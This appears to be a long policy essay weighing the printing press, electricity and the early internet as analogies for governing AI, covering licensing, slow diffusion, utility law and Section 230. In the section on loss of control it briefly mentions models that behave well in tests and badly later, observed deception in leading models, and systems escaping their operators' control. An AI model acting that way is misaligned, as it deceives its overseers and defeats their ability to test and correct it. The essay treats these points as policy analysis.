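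The Stationers lobbied to get licensing back. When that failed, they asked for books to be protected as property, and emphasised the interests of authors. The Statute of Anne gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the rights, 14 years of exclusive publication, with another 14 if the author was still alive. Books already in print got 21 years. London booksellers went on claiming permanent rights under the common law until the House of Lords rejected the claim in 1774.

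### Who shaped the rules

Cinar (2025), in *Understanding technology regulation through history*, finds four patterns in the regulation of printing. The authorities supported printing at first, then restricted it once it threatened their interests. Regulation often resulted from dealings between interest groups. When those groups formed an alliance, as the state and the Stationers did, only a disruption from outside could correct the results. Above all, economic power determined who influenced the rules. Cinar concludes that people without money and a direct stake in the technology had little chance of being heard, and that involving a wider range of groups was crucial to preventing monopoly and censorship. He draws a parallel with technology companies' influence over AI rules today in McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025).

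Cinar's point about economic power fits the English record well, though the Stationers, who were rich and well organised, still lost licensing in 1695 and then had to accept a time limit on their rights. His advice to involve more groups is sensible, but this history offers little support for it. Readers, authors and small printers never had an equal part in writing England's press laws, so nobody knows what they would have done with one. Cinar himself offers the case as a way to notice recurring patterns rather than as a source of prescriptions, and warns that the scale, speed and complexity of technologies such as AI have no direct historical parallel.

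Evidence from outside England also suggests that established printers kept rivals out. Dittmar, in *New media, competition and growth*, followed more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities up to 1600. When a firm's owner-manager died prematurely, its output fell sharply, but new firms entered the city's market and competition increased for a long time afterwards. These deaths were unrelated to the prospects of the local book trade, so it is reasonable to think that established printers had been holding competitors back.

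### AI as a cultural technology

Most people who compare AI to the press say little about why the two should be alike. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give a reason in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that we should not see them primarily as intelligent agents. They group the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. Shalizi (2025), one of the four researchers, explains that a cultural technology changes how ideas get from one mind to another. Unlike a steam engine, the press does this, so on this view it is the better comparison for AI, however large the economic effects of either.

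Farrell and Shalizi took the argument further in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They argue that large institutions can't deal with the full detail of the world and so rely on simplified summaries, or "coarse-grainings", such as prices and census categories. Every summary leaves something out, which benefits some people at the expense of others.

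Their best example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Buyers wanted to order wheat without inspecting it, so the trade sorted grain into a few broad grades. Honest traders benefited, but the owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain for the whole batch to reach a higher grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt cheated, but they struggled to organise against the system because the grades looked like a technical matter and the unfairness was hard to explain.

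On this account, a language model is a summary of an enormous amount of text, and people will fight over what it leaves out. If a government agency uses a model to sort thousands of public comments on a proposed rule, the model will probably identify the common complaints well, but it may miss the one comment describing a problem that nobody at the agency had thought of. Political censorship can also cause omissions. Developers in China train models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and an official who relies on such a model may not notice what is missing.

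Farrell and Shalizi make a much stronger argument by analogy than the usual one from the printing press. They identify a feature that AI shares with the older technologies, the compression of information, and explain how it leads to blind spots and conflict over who benefits. They can point to this connection in several institutions instead of a single invention. There is also no obvious difference that would undermine the analogy, since models plainly do compress information.

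They also draw a more ambitious conclusion. Building on the work with Gopnik and Evans, they reject as a "category error" the idea that large models are on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own. They observe that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions either, though people have long talked about them as if they did. They want the debate to focus on AI's effects on existing institutions rather than on whether it will transform the human condition.

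### Copying the Bible and writing commentaries on it

Harari uses the printing press as a warning, but he also thinks the comparison leaves out the most important thing about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but not write new commentaries on it, whereas AI can. He concludes, "AI isn't a tool—it is an agent." He made the same argument at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

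Harari's objection covers both composing and deciding. Defenders of the cultural-technology view have a fair answer to the part about composing. Farrell and Shalizi note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that researchers with the right access can trace a model's output back to particular texts and their authors. A model's commentary therefore draws heavily on earlier commentators, as most human commentaries do. But a printer still needed a person to write each new pamphlet, while a propagandist can now have a language model write it. This difference matters for any prediction about how much persuasive text people will encounter.

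The cultural-technology view has a weaker answer on whether AI systems make decisions. Farrell and Shalizi may be right that models have no intentions of their own, but agency doesn't require intentions. A coding agent chooses its own steps even if the model inside it is only a summary of human writing. A lack of intentions therefore doesn't guarantee that people will stay in control of what these systems do. Bureaucracies, which Farrell and Shalizi also compare to AI, are a closer comparison than print because they act, but the people inside them, like those inside corporations, can refuse an order.

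Harari goes too far in the other direction when he says that AI isn't a tool. Someone who asks a chatbot about the Reformation and reads the answer is using it much as an earlier reader used a book, so the printing press is a reasonable comparison for that use. The comparison works poorly for an agent with access to a company's computers, even if the chatbot and the agent use the same model.

Printed pages did harm only through human decisions, as in the witch trials. Kramer's manual contained detailed instructions, but a magistrate had to read them, believe them and open a case, and in about three-quarters of the cities studied no magistrate did. An AI agent can carry out many kinds of instructions itself. To the extent that AI agents act without such human decisions, they differ from the press in a critical way.

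### Licences, incumbents and time

The press is most useful as a guide to struggles over information. Rulers tried to control printing because it could weaken their authority, and governments have the same reason to control chatbots' answers. The history of the Stationers also suggests that when a government relies on the leading firms to enforce licensing rules, those firms can use the rules against competitors. A few companies lead in AI too, and some laws under discussion would require permits to develop advanced models.

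That is a reason to design permits carefully, but it does not show that governments should have none. The Crown licensed opinions, while a permit for an AI system could depend on what the system can do. English licensing ended in 1695 because the act had an expiry date, which forced Parliament to consider the complaints against it. Legislators could put an expiry date in an AI law too, and not let the companies that hold the permits enforce it.

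The history of the printing press doesn't show whether people can control AI systems that act on their own. Society's survival of printing is no reassurance, because nobody ever had to stop a press that was choosing its own steps. The religious wars don't predict what such systems will do either, because those wars came about through people whom print had persuaded or alarmed.

Even for struggles over information, the comparison gives little reason to expect a quick adjustment. The Stationers' charter came 81 years after England's first press, and a copyright law, the Statute of Anne, came after 234 years. According to Dittmar, printing also changed little between 1500 and 1800, so Parliament was making rules for much the same machine that Caxton's successors had used two centuries earlier.

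## Electricity: slow diffusion and rules for each use

People compare AI to electricity to argue that AI will change the economy slowly, that governments should regulate its uses rather than the technology itself, or that it should become a public utility. Each argument relies on a different part of electricity's history, so one can be sound even if the others are not.

### Why factories gained so late

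Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to the History News Network. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper about the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts running at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine. When electric motors arrived, many owners kept the old shafts and belts and turned them with motors, one for each group of machines. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, explains that this "group drive" could even lower measured productivity, because the old engines stayed in place as idle equipment. The big savings came when owners gave each machine its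 own motor, which let them put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines to suit the work. But it made no sense to scrap a steam plant that still ran well, so the new factories appeared first in booming industries such as tobacco, and elsewhere only as old buildings wore out.

The table shows the share of power in American factories that came from electric motors, calculated from Atack and Bateman's horsepower figures in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. The starting date, 1884, comes from Devine (1983).

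| Year | Years since the first factory motor | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5 | Less than 1 percent |
| 1899 | 15 | About 5 percent |
| 1909 | 25 | 25 percent |
| 1919 | 35 | 55 percent |
| 1929 | 45 | 82 percent |

Productivity in American manufacturing began to grow much faster only after the First World War. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the surge to a new kind of factory based on the dynamo. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was probably not the only cause, since immigration fell sharply in the same period, which made labour more expensive and gave owners another reason to reorganise.

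### From a new model to a changed workplace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use David's account to support their prediction that AI's economic effects will take decades. In their terms, a new language model is a method, a coding tool that uses it is an application, and adoption begins when people start to use the tool.

A better method doesn't guarantee a useful application. The medical software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet recognized it. Development is also slow when errors can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in a few hours by playing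 against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers had to prevent crashes while the cars learned.

Many more people have tried AI than rely on it. A quarter of American businesses use it, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said daily.

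Whether generative AI is spreading slowly depends on the technology it is compared with. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used it, while personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that people used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response to their essay, objects that better comparisons are smartphones, search engines and social media, which took years rather than decades to take off. It adds that a survey of adults leaves out AI that companies connect directly to their own software.

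The share of working hours is more comparable to the factory figures than the share of firms, because a firm counts as a user however little it uses AI. By that rough comparison, AI spread about as far in under two years as electric motors did in their first five to fifteen. Forty years therefore looks like a poor default assumption, although AI's later stages may not be as quick.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why AI's spread feels faster than the internet's. In the 1990s a household had to buy a computer, put up with a slow connection and wait for useful websites to appear, so people learned to use the internet while it was reaching them. A new AI feature reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering,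 less than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day.

That example also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. When OpenAI's GPT-5 began switching users to a thinking model automatically, use of these models rose dramatically. The change didn't require users to change their habits or companies to rebuild factories. Software development has moved quickly too. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. A year later, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's coding agent had written about 90 percent of its own code.

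In David's account, factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity, and many organisations that adopt AI must do the same. A hospital has to decide who checks an AI system's advice and who is liable when it is wrong, and such decisions can stall for years. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. But part of the delay in David's account came from waiting for buildings to wear out, and most firms can use AI on the computers they already have. The comparison therefore gives reason to expect a lag between AI's invention and its economic effects, but doesn't show how long the lag will be.

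The economy as a whole still looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and jobs and pay were increasing for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. He accepted that describing AI as a "normal technology" fitted much of this evidence, but he was less confident that the description would fit AI's dangers.

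### Harms that don't wait for diffusion

A technology can kill people long before it changes the economy. In 1889, when electric motors supplied less than 1 percent of American factory power, overhead wires were already killing people in New York. Slow diffusion therefore offers little protection against harms that a few users can cause, such as cyberattacks.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, a system's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

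In phishing, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to come later, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they propose having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker used AI.

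Their best historical evidence comes from computer security. Programs called fuzzers feed huge numbers of unexpected inputs into software to find its flaws. They have been better at this than people for years, and anyone can download them. Fuzzers could have given attackers the advantage, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made fuzzers part of routine testing.

This is encouraging, though a fuzzer only finds a fault. Someone still has to work out how to exploit it, get into a network and decide what to do there. An AI agent can do much of that work as well, so we can't tell from the history of fuzzers whether defenders will keep their advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor also say the earlier transitions were painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

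Their own argument about diffusion raises another problem for resilience. To defend itself with AI, a hospital has to find the money, hire or train staff and replace old equipment, and thousands of other hospitals, schools and power companies have to do the same. If organisations adopt AI slowly, which protects jobs, their defences will also improve slowly, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it appears.

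Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect resilience to happen by itself. They say American governments have invested too little in it, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. Still, they prefer it to what they call extraordinary intervention. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The November 2026 draft bill that would require permits to develop advanced AI probably has the first two features, but it lacks the third because Congress would have to pass it.

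They also argue that restrictions gain little time. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, so keeping a dangerous capability from the public would require ever tighter controls. But a delay of a few months can complement investment in resilience if defenders use it to repair their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

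Their argument about loss of control relies more directly on slow adoption. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would therefore fail long before anyone trusted it with a power station. Careful organisations do behave this way, and the practice catches obvious failures. It works less well against a system that behaves well in tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can manage with monitoring and other safeguards.

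The protection also depends on who adopts the system first. AI companies use new models in their own research before hospitals or banks get them, so a slow rollout elsewhere provides no check at that stage. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

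*AI is Not Normal Technology* rightly argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, and that we can learn little from it about the technology they are adopting. Institutions may matter most in debates about employment, but to judge what a dangerous system could do, we have to look at the system itself.

### How electricity became safer

The argument for regulating uses of AI draws on the history of electricity. Governments never had to decide whether electricity as such was safe. People made rules for wires, buildings and appliances, and electricity became an ordinary part of life. *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022) looks for lessons for AI in this history. Neither Clarke nor Cooke is a historian, and Clarke thought their account was more likely than not to contain an important error, so its finer details may be unreliable.

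In 1889 a lineman died in a tangle of overhead wires above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan, as several city aldermen looked on. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Electric Wire Slaughter". Electric companies went to court to resist regulation, but New York required them to bury high-voltage lines. Most of the city's electrical system was briefly switched off for the work, and New Yorkers celebrated the end of 1889 largely by candlelight and gaslight.

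Insurers had started earlier. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters published one of the first sets of rules for installing electrical equipment, and insurers charged less to cover buildings that followed them. In 1897 engineers and professional bodies produced the National Electrical Code, which later became the basis for government rules. Underwriters Laboratories, which tested wires, sockets and switches, published a list of approved products in 1898.

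Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to focus on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. The history of electricity only partly supports this view, because electrical safety came from general rules for components as well as specific rules for places and appliances. The same rules for sockets and wires applied in a bakery and a bank, and Underwriters Laboratories tested products before people relied on them. The closest equivalent in AI might be a test that every model has to pass before release, whatever its buyers plan to do with it.

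These rules worked partly because electrical accidents were easy to see and usually traceable. Investigators could inspect a burnt building and find the faulty wire. Some uses of AI are similar. When a self-driving car hits someone, people know it happened and which company to ask. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its licence after poor safety results and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Other harms are much harder to notice or trace. Researchers still disagree about what social media's recommendation systems have done to their users, and the Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot didn't notice.

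People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a visible accident. Thomas Edison's company sold direct current, and he used the deaths in New York to argue for a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold. Both kinds were dangerous at high voltage, and burying the wires was the sensible response to either. Edison opposed burying them, arguing that it would only move the deaths into manholes and houses. Gas companies, whose lamps caused more fires and deaths than electric ones, also encouraged the fear of electricity. Some New Yorkers refused to have doorbell wires in their homes.

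Engineers could correct these mistakes because they understood the physics, and the physics didn't change. A current *I* heats a wire of resistance *R* at a rate of *I*²*R*, so doubling the current produces four times as much heat in any building. An engineer can use this formula to calculate how much current a wire can safely carry, and choose a fuse that melts before the current exceeds that limit. A laboratory that tested one socket learned something about every socket of the same design.

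No similar formula predicts what an AI model will do. Its behaviour depends on the request, the data and the other software it can access, and tests can mislead badly even for a single narrow use, as they did with the sepsis tool. Rule-makers also had more time to adapt to electricity. Sixteen years passed between the insurers' first rules and the national code, whereas AI companies replace their leading models several times a year.

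Electrical accidents also stayed small enough for people to learn from them. A faulty wire could burn down a house, or at worst part of a city, but the fault couldn't copy itself into other houses. Insurers could insure thousands of buildings because only a few would burn in any year. A flaw in a widely used AI model, however, could affect all its customers in the same week. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger and cite the worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s to argue against letting a few companies dominate.

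The critical feature of electricity is that people could learn from repeated accidents that were local and traceable. AI in cars and medical devices mostly shares this feature, so rules for each use suit it well. AI that could help with a large attack and systems that escape their operators' control lack it, because the first serious incident might be too big to serve as a lesson.

Rules for each use also require someone to define the use. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling all insurance or hiring "high-risk", since an insurer might use AI to decide a claim or only to read the text of a scanned form. A model still in training has no use yet in the ordinary sense, so a health regulator or bank supervisor has no reason to inspect it. If the danger arises inside the laboratory, someone else needs the authority to inspect the model there.

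A legal review on Jotwell points out that the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not extend to laws on harms that people already suffer, such as those from deepfakes. They object to drastic measures against a superintelligence that they don't expect, and lawmakers who cite "normal technology" as a reason to do nothing have misread them.

### A utility like electricity or water

Sam Altman said in 2026 that he saw "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". In everyday speech this might mean only that people will buy AI as they need it and take it for granted. In law, a public utility is a business with special duties, because its customers depend on it and can't easily go elsewhere.

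In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) explains how American law came to treat certain businesses as public utilities, including railways, telephone companies, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers have always decided by analogy, comparing each new business with existing utilities rather than applying a checklist. Sitaraman identifies the features that made these comparisons reasonable. Utilities tend to supply something that many other activities need, and to sell services rather than goods. They also usually face limited competition. There may be room for only one or a few efficient suppliers, the service may become more valuable as more people join, or customers may find it expensive to switch.

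Electricity distribution has all of these features except the gain from more people joining. A second company would have to run another set of wires down the same street, at great cost and for little benefit. This combination of dependence and weak competition matters most for utility law.

AI is too varied to have or lack the feature as a whole. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) divides the industry into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. Comparing each layer with Sitaraman's features gives mixed results.

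| Layer | Who depends on it | State of competition | Fit with utility law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cloud companies and AI developers | Few makers of advanced chips, and factories are very expensive | Partial, since chips are goods that a buyer can own and resell |
| Cloud computing | Developers and most business users | A few companies own most of the capacity, and moving elsewhere can be costly | Strong |
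| Models | Companies that build products on them | Few leading developers, but real rivalry and downloadable alternatives | Partial |
| Applications | Mostly their own users | Usually many suppliers | Weak, with exceptions for dominant products |

The case is strongest for cloud computing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power (Goodman 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*). Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that the industry's concentration stems from the structure of the technology. If so, the concentration is unlikely to disappear as the market matures.

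The case is weaker for AI models. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell rapidly, which would be unlikely if a monopoly could charge what it liked. However, competition could weaken if investors stopped subsidising AI companies.

Utility law also offers tools other than price controls. Structural separation would stop a cloud company from owning AI products that compete with its customers' products. Nondiscrimination rules would make the company offer everyone equal terms. Narechania's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* proposes such rules for both models and hardware. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch providers. A government could also run a public cloud as an alternative. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2026 proposal to create one from data centres left stranded by a crash in AI investment.

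Such rules needn't hold an industry back. In the 1920s Britain had many separate electricity suppliers and higher prices than the United States, because large, efficient power stations needed a national grid and no company had a reason to build one. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build the grid, and Clarke and Cooke report that Britain caught up with American practice within nine years. In 1990 the government began to privatise the industry, partly because public ownership had become inefficient once the grid existed. Britain needed different rules at different stages, and that is a more useful lesson for AI than any particular rule from 1926.

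But utility law deals mainly with economic power, reliability and access, and is much less useful against misuse or loss of control. An electricity company doesn't ask what a customer plans to do with the current, and universal access is one of the goals Sitaraman lists. An AI company may have to refuse some requests and turn away some customers. The law could allow this and still protect access if it forbade only unequal treatment of customers in similar situations. A company could then serve a hospital and refuse a criminal gang. Someone would still have to define which refusals are legitimate, or a company could use safety as an excuse to shut out a competitor.

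A proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, combines the two kinds of rule. According to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026), it would separate AI infrastructure from AI systems, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. It would also require federal charters and safety testing. The separation addresses the power of companies that own data centres, but could leave a dangerous model just as dangerous. The safety testing has to deal with that risk, and the reasons for testing come from what AI systems can do, whether or not AI resembles a utility.

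## The internet: one history, two opposite lessons

Supporters and opponents of new AI laws both cite the early internet. In the 1990s the American government chose to regulate online business lightly, and companies such as Amazon and Google grew into some of the largest in the world. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants Congress to treat AI the same way. Senator Blumenthal sees the same policy as a failure. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," he said at the 2023 hearing, according to Hendrix. He listed Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post, among Congress's past mistakes.

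Parmy Olson, the columnist who thought the comparison with steam too rosy, recommends the internet as the best single parallel for AI because people can still feel its harms as well as its benefits. Olson is right that recent history is harder to romanticise. But researchers have had less time to work out what caused what, and both lessons are claims about causes. Cruz has to show that light rules built the industry, and Blumenthal has to show that earlier laws would have prevented harm. Either could be wrong about the internet itself, a possibility that Walton's second question covers.

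### A shield for online services

Section 230 grew out of two court rulings that compared online services to different things. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a library or newsstand, since neither is expected to read everything it carries. In 1995 a state court treated its rival Prodigy like a newspaper, because Prodigy screened users' messages for offensive language. A brokerage that a user had accused of fraud could therefore sue Prodigy as the publisher of the accusation. Together, the rulings made it legally risky for a service to screen what users posted on its message boards.

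Congress removed that risk the next year. Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. Facebook can also delete some posts without becoming responsible for the rest.

The Clinton administration set out its wider policy in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the White House published in July 1997. The administration wanted private companies to lead, industry to regulate itself where possible, and governments to impose no new taxes on online trade. Clinton issued a directive telling federal agencies to let the paper's principles guide them (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). Cruz incorrectly remembers this as an executive order that Clinton signed into law.

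The administration wanted some legal rules for the internet. Its officials wrote that many businesses and consumers were wary of online trade because they couldn't predict how the law would treat it. They supported common contract rules, measures against fraud and stronger copyright, and accepted that self-regulation might not be enough for electronic payments. In 1998 Congress passed two laws that put duties on websites. One makes a site's protection from copyright suits depend on removing pirated material when the owner complains. The other requires a parent's consent before a site collects personal data from a child under 13.

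### What built the industry

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz contrasts Clinton's light touch with a European policy of "heavy-handed prior approval", which he says "killed the tech industry" there. He adds that the American and EU economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American economy is now more than 50 percent larger.

Part of this argument is plausible. If one post in a million led to a lawsuit, a service with 100 million posts a day would face 100 lawsuits a day. Few young companies could have paid to defend them all, even if they won every case. Section 230 let them get most of these cases dismissed early, so it probably helped services that depend on users' posts, such as Facebook, YouTube and Yelp. The law mattered much less to a company selling its own books or phones.

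The European half of the comparison is much weaker. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 barred member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services. It also protected hosts from liability for users' posts if they removed illegal material once they knew about it. Europe did have stricter privacy law from the 1990s, but its best-known privacy regulation, the GDPR, applied only from 2018, 20 years after Google was founded.

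Cruz's economic figures cover far more than technology. Since 1993 the American population has grown by roughly 30 percent, and the population of the countries now in the EU by less than 10 percent. That difference alone would explain close to half of a 50 percent gap. Cruz gives shale oil and gas as a second cause. Mike Masnick of Techdirt also blames regulation for Europe's dependence on American platforms, but the Economist passage he quotes is about decades of over-regulation across the whole European economy, a broader claim than Cruz's and easier to believe.

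China's government licensed and censored websites from early on, and Alibaba and Tencent still became giants. This weakens the argument that light rules were essential, although the government also kept out many of the companies' American rivals.

Public funding of the internet came before light regulation. The White House conceded in 1997 that government had played a part in financing the early internet, but this understated its role. The US Defense Department paid for the first network, ARPANET, and the National Science Foundation paid for its successor. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, which European governments fund, and CERN gave the technology away in 1993. As late as December 1992, Al Gore, the vice-president-elect, wanted the federal government to build fast new networks and then hand them to industry. Simon, in the *Wilson Quarterly*, calls the administration's later faith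 in private leadership "an extraordinary turnabout".

Open standards let newcomers build on this work without asking permission, since anyone could follow the published specifications to write a browser or put up a website. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, responded to the White House paper by listing the ways its work already fitted the principles (W3C, 1997). For web standards, self-regulation worked much as the administration had hoped.

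Telephone companies, by contrast, faced heavy regulation. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission made AT&T let customers attach other firms' equipment, later including modems, to its network. In 1980 the commission left data services unregulated but kept strict duties on the companies whose lines carried them. Most Americans could phone a local internet provider for a flat monthly charge, while many Europeans paid by the minute.

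Anyone who wants AI to repeat the internet's experience of the 1990s should therefore copy some of that era's heavy rules as well as its light ones. Young internet companies reached their customers over lines whose owners had to carry the traffic, whereas young AI companies rent computing power from cloud companies that have no such general duty and often sell competing products.

### What Congress could have done about social media

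Senator Durbin told the 2023 hearing that the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without attention. The harm is real in many individual cases, but researchers still disagree about its overall size. Some of the better evidence comes from Facebook's gradual rollout to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared colleges that got Facebook earlier and later, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. Facebook was then very different from the video feeds a 13-year-old uses now.

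Courts have begun to assign blame, though researchers still disagree. In Los Angeles, a young woman won a verdict against Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, for harming her mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms.

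It is harder to say which law would have prevented such harm. Congress did act early to protect children. The 1996 act that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to show minors indecent material online, but the Supreme Court struck that part down. In 2018 Congress withdrew Section 230's protection from services that knowingly assist sex trafficking and created a new federal offence. Three years later the Government Accountability Office had found only one prosecution under it. And no one in 1996 could have written sensible rules for recommendation feeds, since Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until 2006.

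Blumenthal's lesson is stronger if he means the years after the problems became visible. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Even Cruz seems to accept this part of the lesson. He wants to ban social media accounts for children under 13 and to stop companies from using algorithms to push content to anyone under 17. He and Senator Amy Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes when the victim complains.

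So each side can defend a claim about the internet's history, but a narrower one than its slogan. Light rules helped one kind of internet business grow, on foundations that governments had paid for. Congress was slow to respond when that business changed and evidence of harm appeared.

### Print, broadcasting and the law of the horse

The Supreme Court struck down the 1996 ban on indecent material online because it saw the internet as more like print than broadcasting. In *Reno v. ACLU*, decided in June 1997, the government relied on an earlier ruling that let regulators punish a radio station for broadcasting indecent language. The Court answered that broadcasting was a special case because it had a long history of regulation, frequencies were scarce, and programmes could reach people at home without their choosing them. The justices found none of these features online. They compared a person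 with a web page to a pamphleteer and gave the internet the same strong protection as print.

This was a good argument by analogy. The justices identified the features that had justified tighter control of radio and checked whether the internet had them. But one of their findings, that users rarely came across pornography by accident, depended on people having to look for pages, as they did in 1997. A modern feed selects what users see next, so in this respect it is more like broadcasting. In June 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and the majority stressed how much the internet had changed since the 1990s.

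Even the names people gave the internet implied different policies. In his survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof on three of them. "World Wide Web" suggests something that grew by itself and that nobody can regulate. "Information Superhighway" suggests infrastructure that the nation pays for and the federal government regulates, which is close to what Gore wanted in 1992. "Cyberspace" could mean a new frontier, or one more territory with property rules and state control. The US military treated cyberspace as a literal domain of conflict, like land and sea, which expanded its role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

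Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, doubted that the internet needed its own law. In a 1996 talk he compared the new subject of cyberlaw to a course on "the law of the horse". Courts decide many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but he argued that a student who wants to understand them should study contracts and torts. He also warned that lawyers' beliefs about computers were "highly likely to be false", and that his own knowledge would be out of date within five years.

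Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that lawyers could learn something general from the internet, namely how design can control behavior as law does. No law specifically forbids stealing a skyscraper, since its size prevents the theft. Programmers' design choices likewise limit what people can do online, and a government can influence those choices. Crootof and Ard (2025) argue in *Technology Law* that both men missed a middle position, studying the problems that recur whenever technology changes. They advise lawyers to start by asking which legal questions a technology makes uncertain, rather than what is new about it.

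Easterbrook's advice works well for AI when an existing rule covers the harm. A chatbot's false accusation can ruin someone's reputation just as a newspaper's can, and judges have centuries of defamation law to apply. The advice works less well when a system's design creates a danger that no court has considered. Lessig's point is then more useful, since a rule about how developers build and test the system may prevent harm that a later lawsuit couldn't undo.

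A comparison that a judge chooses for one case can also have consequences beyond it. In the mid-2000s, American courts tended to treat search engines like newspaper editors, so a judge could not order Google to run an advertisement, just as a judge could not order a newspaper to print an article. This comparison protects a company by treating its selection as its own speech, while Section 230 protects it on the opposite ground, that the speech belongs to somebody else.

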